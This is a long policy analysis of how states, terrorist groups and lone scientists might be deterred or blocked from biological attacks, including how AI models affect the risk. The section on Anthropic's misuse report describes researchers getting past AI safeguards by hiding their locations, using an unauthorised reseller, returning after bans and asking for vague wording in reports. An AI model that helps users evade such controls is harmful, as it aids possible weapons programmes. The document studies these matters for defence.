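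"Human-caused" covers a government, a terrorist group and a scientist working alone, so the figure does not show which of these the experts feared. If most of the extra 1.2 percentage points come from people who could not have made a weapon without help, threats of retaliation will do little to reduce them. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, tries to estimate terrorism risk from the results of AI tests, and the experts in it disagree about how much lone attackers add to that risk.

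The research group Active Site later ran a randomised trial of whether access to AI models helped people with laboratory work, and the institute asked forecasters to predict the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* found that the generalists, whom it calls superforecasters, were more accurate than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts.

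Forecasters also estimated that the risk of an outbreak would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory. If the risk came only from people who lacked skill, and nothing else held them back, it would probably rise about fivefold. The forecasters presumably thought that much of the risk comes from skilled people or governments that do not need the help, or that would-be attackers face other obstacles, including their own reluctance.

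### The "Viral Uplift" exercises

Surveys collect separate opinions, but officials in a crisis have to decide together. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises that RAND ran with 119 participants, including senior government officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the "Viral Uplift" scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, and several states and non-state groups then race to get similar weapons.

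The participants disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or only strengthens abilities that people already have. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular dangerous actors, and about what should trigger escalation or deter an opponent. Their recommendations depended on how they settled these questions. The disagreement about what should trigger escalation is a problem for deterrence, because officials who cannot agree on a threshold will have trouble explaining it to an attacker.

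Participants gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. This fits the scenario, in which the first outbreak is an accident that deterrence could not have prevented. Surveillance also helps whether the next outbreak comes from a government, a terrorist or nature. The exercises do not show how likely the scenario is, because RAND's designers chose what would happen.

### Estimating events that have almost never happened

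Nobody can check forecasts of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people against thousands of outcomes, as rain forecasters can with their predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's two figures illustrate the problem. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 97 per cent if the true risk is 0.3 per cent a year, and about 86 per cent if it is 1.5 per cent. A quiet decade would therefore hardly favour one figure over the other. It would take nearly 60 quiet years to double the odds of the lower figure relative to the higher one, and the technology would have changed greatly by then.

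So the level of any of these estimates deserves little trust. The change from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent is more useful, because the same people answered both questions, and a habit of guessing too high or too low would affect both answers. It shows what informed people think drives the risk. They may be wrong about that, and they were wrong about how soon AI would reach the level that worried them.

The most promising approach is to break the large question into smaller ones that researchers can check. The laboratory trial did this for one link in the chain, and the specialists predicted the result less accurately than the generalists. Researchers could do the same for other links, for example by asking forecasters how many suppliers will spot a suspicious order in a test. There is no similar trial for the attacker's decision, because researchers cannot randomly assign would-be attackers to face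 a threat of retaliation and count how many give up.

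## Government and policy plans that sort attackers

Unlike forecasters, governments can't leave open who the attacker will be. They have to choose which measures to fund, and a measure that stops one attacker may not stop another. American planners have usually focused on a main enemy, which was terrorists after 2001 and has been China and Russia since 2023. Many biosecurity specialists prefer a plan that deters states and blocks everyone else.

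### From terrorists to China and Russia

After the anthrax letters, American spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to several billion dollars a year. The government began installing BioWatch air sensors in 2003. In 2004 Congress passed the Project BioShield Act, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and drugs that had no commercial market. In his biodefence directive that April, President Bush still called deterrence the historical cornerstone of American defence, but warned that a covert biological attack could leave the attacker anonymous.

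In its study of biological deterrence, the National Defense University attributes this emphasis on denial partly to the difficulty of threatening terrorists. Denial was a reasonable choice even if some terrorists can be deterred, because vaccines also help against natural disease and hostile states.

In August 2023 the Pentagon published its first Biodefense Posture Review, which shifted its attention from extremist groups to states. The Pentagon now considered China the main long-term challenge and Russia the other leading concern. It thought both governments were skilled at spreading false information that could hamper attribution and make people distrust medicines. The tools it planned to use changed less. The reforms it announced were mostly about coping with an attack, and covered early warning, the readiness of American forces, a faster response and better coordination under a new Biodefense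 Council.

Interest in deterring those states came later. According to a workshop summary from CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, there had been little concern two years earlier about whether American deterrence suited biological weapons. Officials had relied on "integrated deterrence", a promise that the whole government would respond to a threat, and on the strong taboo against using disease as a weapon. The Pentagon has since taken a new interest in the question. Most experts expect an attacker to act covertly, so the centre considers timely detection and attribution central to deterrence. It thinks the necessary technologies largely exist but that nobody has combined them into one system.

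The National Defense University study also warns that relying on denial alone is risky. Diane DiEuliis, one of its co-authors, makes the same case in a 2026 article with James Giordano, mainly on the grounds that denial is reactive. No detection system can guarantee early warning of a new agent, and soldiers and civilians fall ill while medicines are developed, made and delivered. A defender who only treats the sick does little to punish the attacker. And as more people gain the ability to make weapons, defenders have to prepare for more kinds of attack than they have the resources for.

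In the earlier table of invented numbers, denial alone does not deter the state. With a 50 per cent chance of success and a gain of 10, it expects to gain 5 if it fears no retaliation. Defences that cut its chance of success to 20 per cent still leave it expecting to gain 2, so it attacks. If the defender also threatens retaliation, the state holds back when it sees at least a 5 per cent chance of being traced, compared with 13 per cent without the defences.

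### Limiting what groups can do and changing what states want

Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane state the division of labour most clearly in their essay for NTI, which proposes limiting the capabilities of non-state actors and shaping the incentives of states. (Kane headed the United Nations' disarmament office during the 2013 investigation in Syria.) They reason that export controls and laboratory security will only delay a government, because it can usually build what it cannot buy, while a small group depends on what others sell, publish or fail to lock up. To change states' incentives, they propose more openness about legitimate research, better tracing of outbreaks and firmer consequences for breaking the rules.

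Plans that separate states from non-state attackers match a common reading of history. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, describes states as able to make biological weapons but unlikely to launch a large attack soon. Lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly tried, with little success because the weapons are hard to build and use. On this reading, most states don't want to attack and most non-state attackers can't, and planners should try to keep it that way.

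CNAS attributes states' restraint to biological weapons being unwieldy and imprecise, and does not mention fear of retaliation in that explanation. If CNAS is right, better biotechnology could weaken that restraint by making the weapons easier to control, and it would then depend more on threats. Planners who say that states are "already deterred" may be relying on the weapons' defects rather than on deterrence.

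### Resolution 1540

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 gives the plan to block non-state actors a basis in international law. In September 2003 President Bush asked the Council to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Early the next year the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan admitted to running a network that had sold nuclear equipment to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April 2004. It binds every UN member, including countries that never joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

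Governments have three main duties under the resolution. They must not support non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, possess or use these weapons. They must also control related materials by accounting for them, guarding them, and policing borders and exports.

The resolution defines a non-state actor as a person or organisation "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This covers more people than the word "terrorist" suggests. If the FBI is right about Bruce Ivins, he counts as a non-state actor even though he worked for the US Army, because nobody had authorised him to post anthrax.

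A Security Council committee monitors how governments carry out these duties, and the Council has extended its mandate to 2032. The committee relies largely on governments' own reports. Its reviews have found biological materials to be among the weaker areas. This is unsurprising, because a country has a handful of sites with nuclear material but may have hundreds of hospitals, universities and companies that handle dangerous microbes.

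Resolution 1540 also shows that the two halves of the plan are hard to separate, because governments have to block the groups, and some governments are poor, distracted or unwilling. A planner who wants a foreign laboratory to lock its freezers therefore has to give a foreign government a reason to insist on it, through money, training or pressure. The resolution's first duty works on states more directly. A government that arms a group breaks a binding rule, which makes it easier for other governments to agree on a punishment.

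### Blocking states and deterring scientists

Blocking has sometimes worked against states, contrary to planners who say that only incentives do. United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 1991 war, and in 1996 they supervised the destruction of Al Hakam, the country's main biological weapons factory. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to dismantle a Soviet anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. These successes depended on a military defeat in Iraq and a willing new government in Kazakhstan, so they are not a model for dealing with Russia or China. They do show that how well blocking works against a state depends on how strong and determined the state is. In this respect, a poor state that imports its equipment somewhat resembles a well-funded group.

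Incentives also work badly on a state that expects to escape blame. The Rajneesh leaders expected to escape it too, so plans for groups need better attribution as much as plans for states do. Planners who treat attribution only as a way to deter states may underfund the police work and public health monitoring that would catch a domestic attacker.

The usual ways of blocking groups are mostly aimed at outsiders who need to order material, get into a building or learn a skill, and a scientist who already works with dangerous microbes has passed those barriers. In 2002 Congress required FBI checks on everyone with access to the most dangerous agents, but such checks catch criminal records and links to terrorism more easily than a change of mind. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists who had studied Ivins's medical records concluded that his history should have kept him from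 getting a security clearance. The people who could have acted on that history did not have the information or did not use it.

A scientist like this has a career to lose and knows how a forensic laboratory works, so he fits the plan for states better than the one for non-state actors.

### RAND's six attackers and nine defences

RAND analysts sort attackers more finely in an August 2026 report on attacks that AI might assist. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), they divide would-be attackers into six profiles, ranging from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life-science research comes close to that of the United States.

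The analysts consider only events about ten times the scale of COVID-19 or larger, and they concentrate on preventing a release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues put reported COVID-19 deaths at 7 million or more, so if scale means reported deaths, the threshold is around 70 million.

This choice of threshold affects the sorting. A government that released something on that scale would probably kill many of its own citizens, and its victims would be far more willing to retaliate with everything they had than after a poisoning. States therefore have their strongest reasons to refrain from the attacks RAND considers. Most terrorist groups want something they could not enjoy after such a disaster, which leaves the few who want mass death or do not understand what they are releasing. The split between deterring states and blocking the rest is clearest for these attacks and much less clear below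 the threshold, where a government can poison one critic and a religious movement can make a town ill to win an election.

RAND finds a trade-off between disrupting attackers and deterring them. Some attackers, such as the ideologically driven groups ScholarPeer cites, are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. State programmes are hard to disrupt but fairly easy to deter. Cutting off information and materials may stop a person with little training, but mostly will not stop a state or a well-funded group, which the defender has to deter instead.

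RAND proposes nine defences in four classes to cover all six attacker profiles. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) lists their aims as managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse early and deterring people from trying. RAND places public health preparedness under deterrence, because an attacker who expects a quick, effective response has less reason to start. Steph Guerra, the RAND report's lead author, told Axios that she wants large public projects to produce biological data for curing diseases, with tiered access so that only legitimate scientists can reach the data most open to misuse.

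An invented example shows why the analysts want several layers and why the profiles matter. Suppose an individual's plot has to get past nine independent barriers, each with a 30 per cent chance of stopping it. The chance of getting past all nine is 0.7 to the ninth power, or about 4 per cent. But a state with its own laboratories, suppliers and AI models might never meet six of those barriers, and its chance of getting past the other three is 34 per cent. An average over both attackers would hide how much weaker the defences are against the state.

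RAND also wants AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs, since the signs each one sees may look like noise on their own. Suppose that one customer in a million is planning an attack, and that each of three organisations notices something ten times as common among plotters as among other people. One sign alone raises the chance that a customer is a plotter to about one in 100,000, which is too low to act on. If the three signs are independent and all appear for the same person, the chance is about one in 1,000. That is still too low to justify an arrest, but it might justify a phone call to an employer. Nearly everyone flagged this way would be innocent, so the scheme needs rules on who sees the data and what they may do with it.

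Several of the plan's defences would be weaker if the United States adopted them alone, because an attacker could use a supplier or an AI model in another country. The hardest defences would take more than four years to build, and until then a government would have to rely on those it already has.

### Attackers who fit neither plan

The historical cases suggest that some attackers are neither easy to block nor easy to deter, so planners may not have the right tool for each one. The judgements in this table are based on those cases and are not RAND's ratings.

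| Attacker | Can controls on knowledge and materials stop it? | Can threats restrain it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained person acting alone | Often | Seldom, if he expects to die or does not care | The ricin plots |
| Scientist with access to microbes | Seldom, without checks on staff | Perhaps, if he expects investigators to find him | The anthrax letters, if the FBI is right |
| Rich, secretive group | Partly | Sometimes, while it still has plans to protect | Aum Shinrikyo |
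| Armed group already under attack | Partly, through military force | Hardly | The Islamic State |
| Weak state | Partly | Yes, if holding back will spare it | Iraq in 1991 |
| Strong state acting in secret | Hardly | Only if it expects exposure and a severe response | The Soviet programme |

Rich, secretive groups are the most worrying non-state attackers. According to ScholarPeer, RAND thinks that well-funded groups are hard to block and that ideologically driven ones are hard to deter. A group that is both well funded and ideologically driven would get past both the plan's defenses and its deterrents. Aum Shinrikyo was such a group, and planners cannot rely on the next one repeating its mistakes.

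Aum's history suggests ordinary policing as a remedy. Large groups need property, money and recruits, so they tend to break ordinary laws long before they have a weapon. A plan that concentrates on microbes and DNA will miss many of these crimes.

A strong state acting in secret poses an equivalent problem, because nobody can keep materials from it and its victims may be unable to prove what it did. The best evidence has come from intercepted messages and from defectors such as Vladimir Pasechnik, who fled to Britain. Both sources can warn a government before the state attacks. A severe response is harder to arrange, as the Russian poisonings showed.

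Some attackers also change category. Axios describes possible attackers as ranging from "lone wolves" to state-backed ones, and a group can become state-backed when a government lends it skills. The group then has a government's means and perhaps little to lose itself. Controls on materials fail against such a group because the sponsor supplies what they were supposed to withhold, so the defender has to fall back on indirect deterrence.

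### Deterrence by resilience

One way round the sorting problem is to look for a defence that works on every attacker. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues proposed such an approach, "deterrence by resilience", in their August 2026 study for Harvard's Belfer Center. They want attackers to lose confidence that a biological attack will succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage, because the country would detect it early, treat people fast and recover quickly. This could work without identifying the attacker or threatening to retaliate.

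They think the older approaches suit weapons that few can make and whose source is clear. But biological skills are spreading through the industries that produce medicines, and the attacker may be a group or a state that takes big risks. They support international limits on AI-enabled biotechnology but advise scepticism about whether they will work.

Their definition of denial covers both making an attack fail and keeping weapons out of an enemy's hands, which is called blocking here. Resilience is largely deterrence by denial, because it persuades the attacker that he will achieve little. The new part is the emphasis on recovery. A country that fails to stop an outbreak can still prevent the collapse the attacker hoped for.

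Most of the plan's proposals are practical, and many would be worth having even if nobody ever attacked. A nationwide monitoring system would test wastewater and could detect unknown microbes, with a trust fund to maintain funding between emergencies. A reserve of private companies would make tests and medicines in a crisis, on the model of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which US airlines promise aircraft to the military. Hospitals would keep staff and contracts ready so that drug trials could start at once. The plan also includes many measures to block attacks, including compulsory checks on DNA orders and their buyers, and safety rules for every laboratory, including those that run experiments for remote customers.

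Whether resilience deters attackers depends on what they want. A government hoping to paralyse an enemy's army gains little if the soldiers recover in a week. A group that wants attention, or a person indifferent to retaliation, may attack anyway. Resilience therefore works against more kinds of attacker than retaliation does, but mainly by limiting what they achieve. Much of the system the study describes is still to be built, so the doubts about advertising defences that do not yet exist apply here too.

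The British government's Biological Security Strategy, published in June 2023, has four tasks, which are to understand, prevent, detect and respond to biological threats. These cover natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks, so planners do not have to assume a particular attacker. The strategy leaves open how Britain would respond to a government caught carrying out a biological attack.

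Soldiers may have to keep fighting while ill or in protective gear. In September 2026 the US Army set out a strategy to be able to "deploy, fight, and win decisively in a bio-contested environment" by 2035 (Tucker, 2026, *AI-powered biowarfare is coming; the Army lays plans to 'fight through' it*). An army that can do this gives an enemy state less reason to use biological weapons on a battlefield, but it offers little protection to a city.

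### Disrupting programmes before they produce a weapon

DiEuliis and Giordano instead apply blocking measures to states. They add two approaches, disruption and diminishment, to denial. Disruption means delaying, degrading or preventing an enemy's work on biological weapons, for instance by intercepting equipment, attacking computer systems or imposing sanctions on the organisations involved. Diminishment means reducing an enemy's capacity over years by limiting access to specialised laboratory equipment, restricting visas and academic exchanges, and screening foreign investment in biotechnology companies.

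Some government plans count disruption, such as seizing shipments, freezing bank accounts and refusing visas, as deterrence because it makes a programme more expensive and risky and so less attractive. Disruption does sometimes deter. A government that has lost two shipments and a bank account may decide that a third attempt is not worth it. But a seized shipment stops work whether or not the government is deterred, and a visa refusal may only change where a scientist trains. Analysts can judge whether disruption blocks a programme by counting what it failed to obtain, but to judge whether disruption deters, they need to know whether officials ever considered giving up.

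DiEuliis and Giordano also want clear policies for diplomatic, economic and military responses, so their approach adds to punishment rather than replacing it. They recognise that pressure may drive a programme further into hiding and that restrictions may slow research that would have saved lives. A government that feels targeted may also conclude that its rivals are preparing for biological war, which is one of the motives that Yassif, Korol and Kane hope to reduce through openness.

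The disagreement is sharpest over China. Cutting scientific contact would make it harder for Chinese laboratories to acquire skills, but foreign colleagues are among the few outsiders who notice when a research group stops publishing or a new building has no obvious purpose. China produces much of the world's biotechnology and many of the ingredients for American medicines, so it is well placed to evade restrictions and retaliate against them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the United States to reduce that dependence and hold structured talks with China about the spread of dangerous biotechnology, like earlier talks on nuclear terrorism. They treat China as both a rival to deter and a partner in keeping that technology from others, since a terrorist who could not buy from an American supplier might try a Chinese one.

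## AI developers' thresholds, trials and misuse reports

Plans to stop groups and individuals from making biological weapons assume that the necessary knowledge is hard to acquire. AI models may weaken that assumption, because they can give almost anyone expert advice. Some of the people who gained the ability to attack would belong to the apocalyptic residual, whom no threat can deter, so the risk would rise even if nobody's motives changed.

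AI could also undo deterrence that already works. In the earlier table of invented numbers, strong defences cut a group's chance of success to 5 per cent, so it held back because it expected to gain 0.5 and lose 0.96. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, to 7 per cent, the expected gain would rise to 0.7 and the group would still hold back. If AI multiplied it by 2.6, to 13 per cent, the expected gain would be 1.3 and the group would attack. The state in the same table expected to lose 24, so it would hold back even if AI made success certain, because success would be worth only 10. The 1.4 is roughly a laboratory trial's best estimate of how much AI helped novices with a typical task, and the 2.6 is roughly the top of the trial's range of uncertainty.

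### Which attackers the companies plan for

The companies that build the most capable models publish thresholds, levels of ability at which they would consider a model dangerous without extra safeguards. Each threshold describes an attacker the model might help.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic's main safeguards at this level are classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones.

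A model reaches the higher threshold if it could replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, which it considers "realistic for real-world threat actors". Aum Shinrikyo nearly fit this description but lacked the right specialist. Anthropic mentions users backed by leading states only at a separate threshold, for AI that could automate or greatly speed up the work of whole research teams. It worries there that very fast progress, for example in weapons development or AI itself, could upset the balance of power between countries.

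OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and meant to satisfy Californian and European laws, has three tiers. A Tier 1 model adds little to what a search engine offers. A Tier 2 model meaningfully helps a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process through connected equipment without human help. None of the tiers refers to governments or terrorist groups.

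OpenAI also still uses its *Preparedness Framework*, under which a model rated High needs safeguards before release and a model rated Critical needs them during development too. In 2025, as a precaution, the company gave a High rating in biology to ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks for users. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, the company worried that the agent might help beginners and make dangerous work easier for experts.

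Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical level for biology, at which a model gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google explains this choice of attacker in its discussion of theft, where it argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it.

Theft matters because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can remove the safeguards. Companies worried about governments need stronger security than those worried about amateurs, because they have to keep out intelligence agencies rather than thieves of moderate skill. Google recommends security designed with insiders and well-funded non-state groups in mind. For models past its higher threshold, Anthropic recommends roughly level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, which is meant to stop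 most operations by the leading cyber powers. Anthropic does not promise to follow its recommendations if other companies don't, because it thinks that if careful companies paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

Google's argument is incomplete. A government may gain less from the model than an amateur would, but it is better able to steal it, and an unprotected copy could then reach a group that could not have stolen it.

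| Company | Attackers with little training | Skilled or well-funded attackers | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower threshold: help with known weapons | Higher threshold: a well-funded team developing a new weapon | Only where AI could automate research teams |
| OpenAI | Tier 2: help with known threats | Tier 3: an expert developing a new threat | Not mentioned in the biology tiers |
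| Google | Covered by the single critical level | Covered only up to medium resources | Mentioned for cyberattacks, not biology |

The companies justify their choices by pointing to the attackers they consider realistic or likely to gain most from AI. They do not argue that governments are already deterred, but the result is much the same as if they did.

### What the trials found

In 2024 RAND asked small teams to plan biological attacks, some with chatbots and some with only the internet, and found no significant difference between their plans. AI models have improved so much since then that the result is now mostly of historical interest.

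The results of more recent trials differ depending on whether participants do practical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four sets the experts had attempted. The models alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

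*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, whose result generalist forecasters predicted better than specialists. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on practical tasks without guidance. The organisers randomly gave about half of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference of one person.

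AI may still have made a difference, since the AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and generally got further before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had expected about 19 per cent of people without AI and 40 per cent of those with it to complete the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It is better evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models than against a modest one.

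Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. For one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly at the planning stage, of whom only 12 (21 per cent) succeeded. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used an approach that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. These findings are some evidence against the conclusion, drawn by some people, that practical skill is a barrier that written advice cannot overcome.

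The trial matters for dissuasion, Ouagrham-Gormley's proposal to publicise how hard biological weapons are to make. Most participants failed even with AI, so the difficulty was real in 2025. But part of it came from errors in the models, and that part is shrinking.

Developers have also begun to run their own trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in November 2026 in which novices used either an early version of Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to plan how to make a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small to give a statistically significant result, so it is weak evidence either way. Reflection is now running laboratory trials for more capable models.

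The choice of comparison can matter as much as the size of the trial. Reflection wanted to know what Beam adds to the help that Kimi K3 already gives. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. Suppose a novice has a 1 per cent chance of success with only the internet, 4 per cent with an existing model and 5 per cent with a new one. The new model increases the chance of success by a quarter on Reflection's measure and fivefold on Google's. If every developer used Reflection's measure, each could truthfully report a small increase while the total risk kept rising.

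### What trials leave out

No trial can measure intent. The Active Site trial gave its volunteers an hourly wage, a safe laboratory and materials, whereas an attacker has to want to kill people, find somewhere to work, buy supplies without arousing suspicion and risk prison. The 5.2 per cent success rate is therefore not the chance that a novice with AI would carry out an attack. The trial could also understate what a determined person can do, since participants had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

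AI might also affect intent by making an attack look easier than it is. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. Some of the plotters in Binder's records switched from poison to bombs, but a plotter who overestimates AI might persist with poison. He would probably still fail, but police would have to find an additional plot.

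### How companies rate their current models

Companies rely heavily on expert judgement because trials take months and new models appear faster than that. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, a 2026 model, as having passed its lower threshold but not its higher one. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

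MCNAIR, an outside reviewer, examined the same finding for the next version, Mythos 5.1. The finding was based mostly on the model's failure to give experts and non-experts good enough strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. MCNAIR points out that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. Even if nine experts all agreed that a model was not useful enough, more than a quarter of all experts could still disagree, so such a small group provides only weak evidence about whether a well-funded team could use the model.

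In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first time any of its models had reached the highest level in that field (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

### Five cases of researchers who hid their countries

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which scientists had used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. The scientists hid their locations because Anthropic does not offer its models in the countries where they worked. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of this kind from its own platform.

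In one case, scientists sought funding for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The work was to be done at a military research institute. Anthropic's classifiers blocked their request to Claude, which they had reached through an unauthorised service. The service later began sending such requests to other companies' models. Anthropic banned its accounts in May, but its operator returned within days. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on bird flu. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks the help they gave was mostly clerical.

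The classifiers did not stop the other three. One user had a model write a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, with the stated aim of weakening the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes with mainly medical goals, and one of the researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons with catastrophic potential, which this research did not involve.

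Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says this was partly because the company was unsure of their aims. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases are not evidence of an imminent threat, but that researchers linked to such states routinely get around its controls, often knowing that their work could have harmful uses.

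All five users were working scientists, unlike the novice in the companies' lower thresholds, and most had institutions or state funding behind them. These cases do not show that lone attackers are rare. Anthropic's 30-day search looked only at institutions linked to states, so it could not have found a lone attacker, and when the classifiers block a novice's first question, little is left to investigate.

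The cases also show that a company can threaten only weak penalties. The penalty was a ban, which one operator evaded within days. Anthropic named nobody in public, so no government faced even exposure, the lowest rung of the escalation ladder. Anthropic had good reason to protect scientists who may be innocent, and it says that it shared findings with the authorities where appropriate. It also points out that most employees of the Soviet weapons organisation Biopreparat thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A user's intentions may therefore reveal little about a programme's purpose.

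AI has mixed effects on attribution. An AI company's records can show what somebody was planning long before an attack, which investigators could rarely see before. But the records exist only if the company keeps them, and there are none if somebody runs a model on his own computer. AI also makes it harder to infer from the skill an attack required who was responsible. Anthropic found this in cyberattacks, where lone operators now run campaigns that used to need skilled teams. In the anthrax case, the Justice Department ruled out some people because they lacked the necessary skill, which will be harder to do when a suspect had a capable AI model.

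### Is the lone attacker the wrong one to plan for?

The five cases are relevant to a criticism AI companies faced in 2026, that they plan mainly for a lone attacker with a pandemic virus and neglect states and organised groups.

The critics have some historical support, since neither the largest programmes nor Aum's were the work of lone amateurs. Planning for pandemics also leaves out toxin attacks, the only biological attacks in Binder's database since 2011. Organised groups are using AI too. Anthropic's disclosure includes a case in Yemen, separate from its biology cases, and The New York Times reports that the context points to the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed movement.

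The criticism is too sweeping, though, because Anthropic's higher threshold concerns a well-funded team and OpenAI's Tier 3 concerns an expert. The best reply to the rest of the criticism is that companies can block people but can hardly deter them. They can refuse requests, close accounts and alert the police, but they cannot impose sanctions or threaten air strikes. An amateur may have no other source of expert help, so a refusal could end his plot. A government has its own scientists and can build another model or download one. It makes sense for companies to focus on the people their refusals affect most and leave governments to deter other governments. RAND's attacker profiles are consistent with a similar division.

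The reply justifies the companies' choice of which questions to refuse better than it justifies their security. Governments are best able to steal a model's weights, so a company that plans only for amateurs will protect them too lightly. Companies also see things that governments do not, and they can pass on warnings about state programmes even though they cannot punish anyone. For research with both medical and military uses, Anthropic now thinks the only safe approach is to limit the most capable biology tools to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This would make it harder for a state programme to use the tools anonymously, but it would not hinder one that can present itself as ordinary medical research.

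Lone attackers may also be becoming able to do what once took a team. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, expects that producing a dangerous new virus will keep requiring fewer people and less money. Kaelber, who uses AI in his own bioengineering research, thinks some AI tools already let moderately skilled people do work that used to need experts, though the tools cannot invent a wholly new virus or replace laboratory supplies. He doubts that slowing the development of chatbots or strengthening their safeguards would do much, because the most important design tools are more specialised. He mainly recommends getting better at fighting pandemics of known viruses, which would help defend against any attacker.

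### Deterring states and denying rogue actors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a well-known proposal for AI as a whole, makes the same split between states and everyone else. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It concerns AI that would far surpass people at almost every intellectual task. They expect that a state with sole control of such AI could dominate other states, and that terrorists with access to advanced AI could make weapons, including biological ones.

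For states they propose deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that tried to gain sole control of such AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through spying and cyberattacks at first and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. For terrorists and other rogue actors they propose nonproliferation, which means tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. They compare this with how governments keep nuclear material and dangerous pathogens out of terrorists' hands. A third part of the strategy is staying competitive, for example by making more chips at home.

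In this report's terms, the plan for states is closer to denial than to punishment. It should persuade a government that its project will fail, and the sabotage blocks the project if the government goes ahead anyway.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the strategy appeared. Nuclear threats are mostly meant to stop a country from using weapons it already has, whereas this threat is meant to stop a country from finishing something, which is closer to preventive war. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that governments cannot observe a rival's progress well enough, so they might miss a breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja reply that deterrence has always involved uncertain information and unclear red lines.

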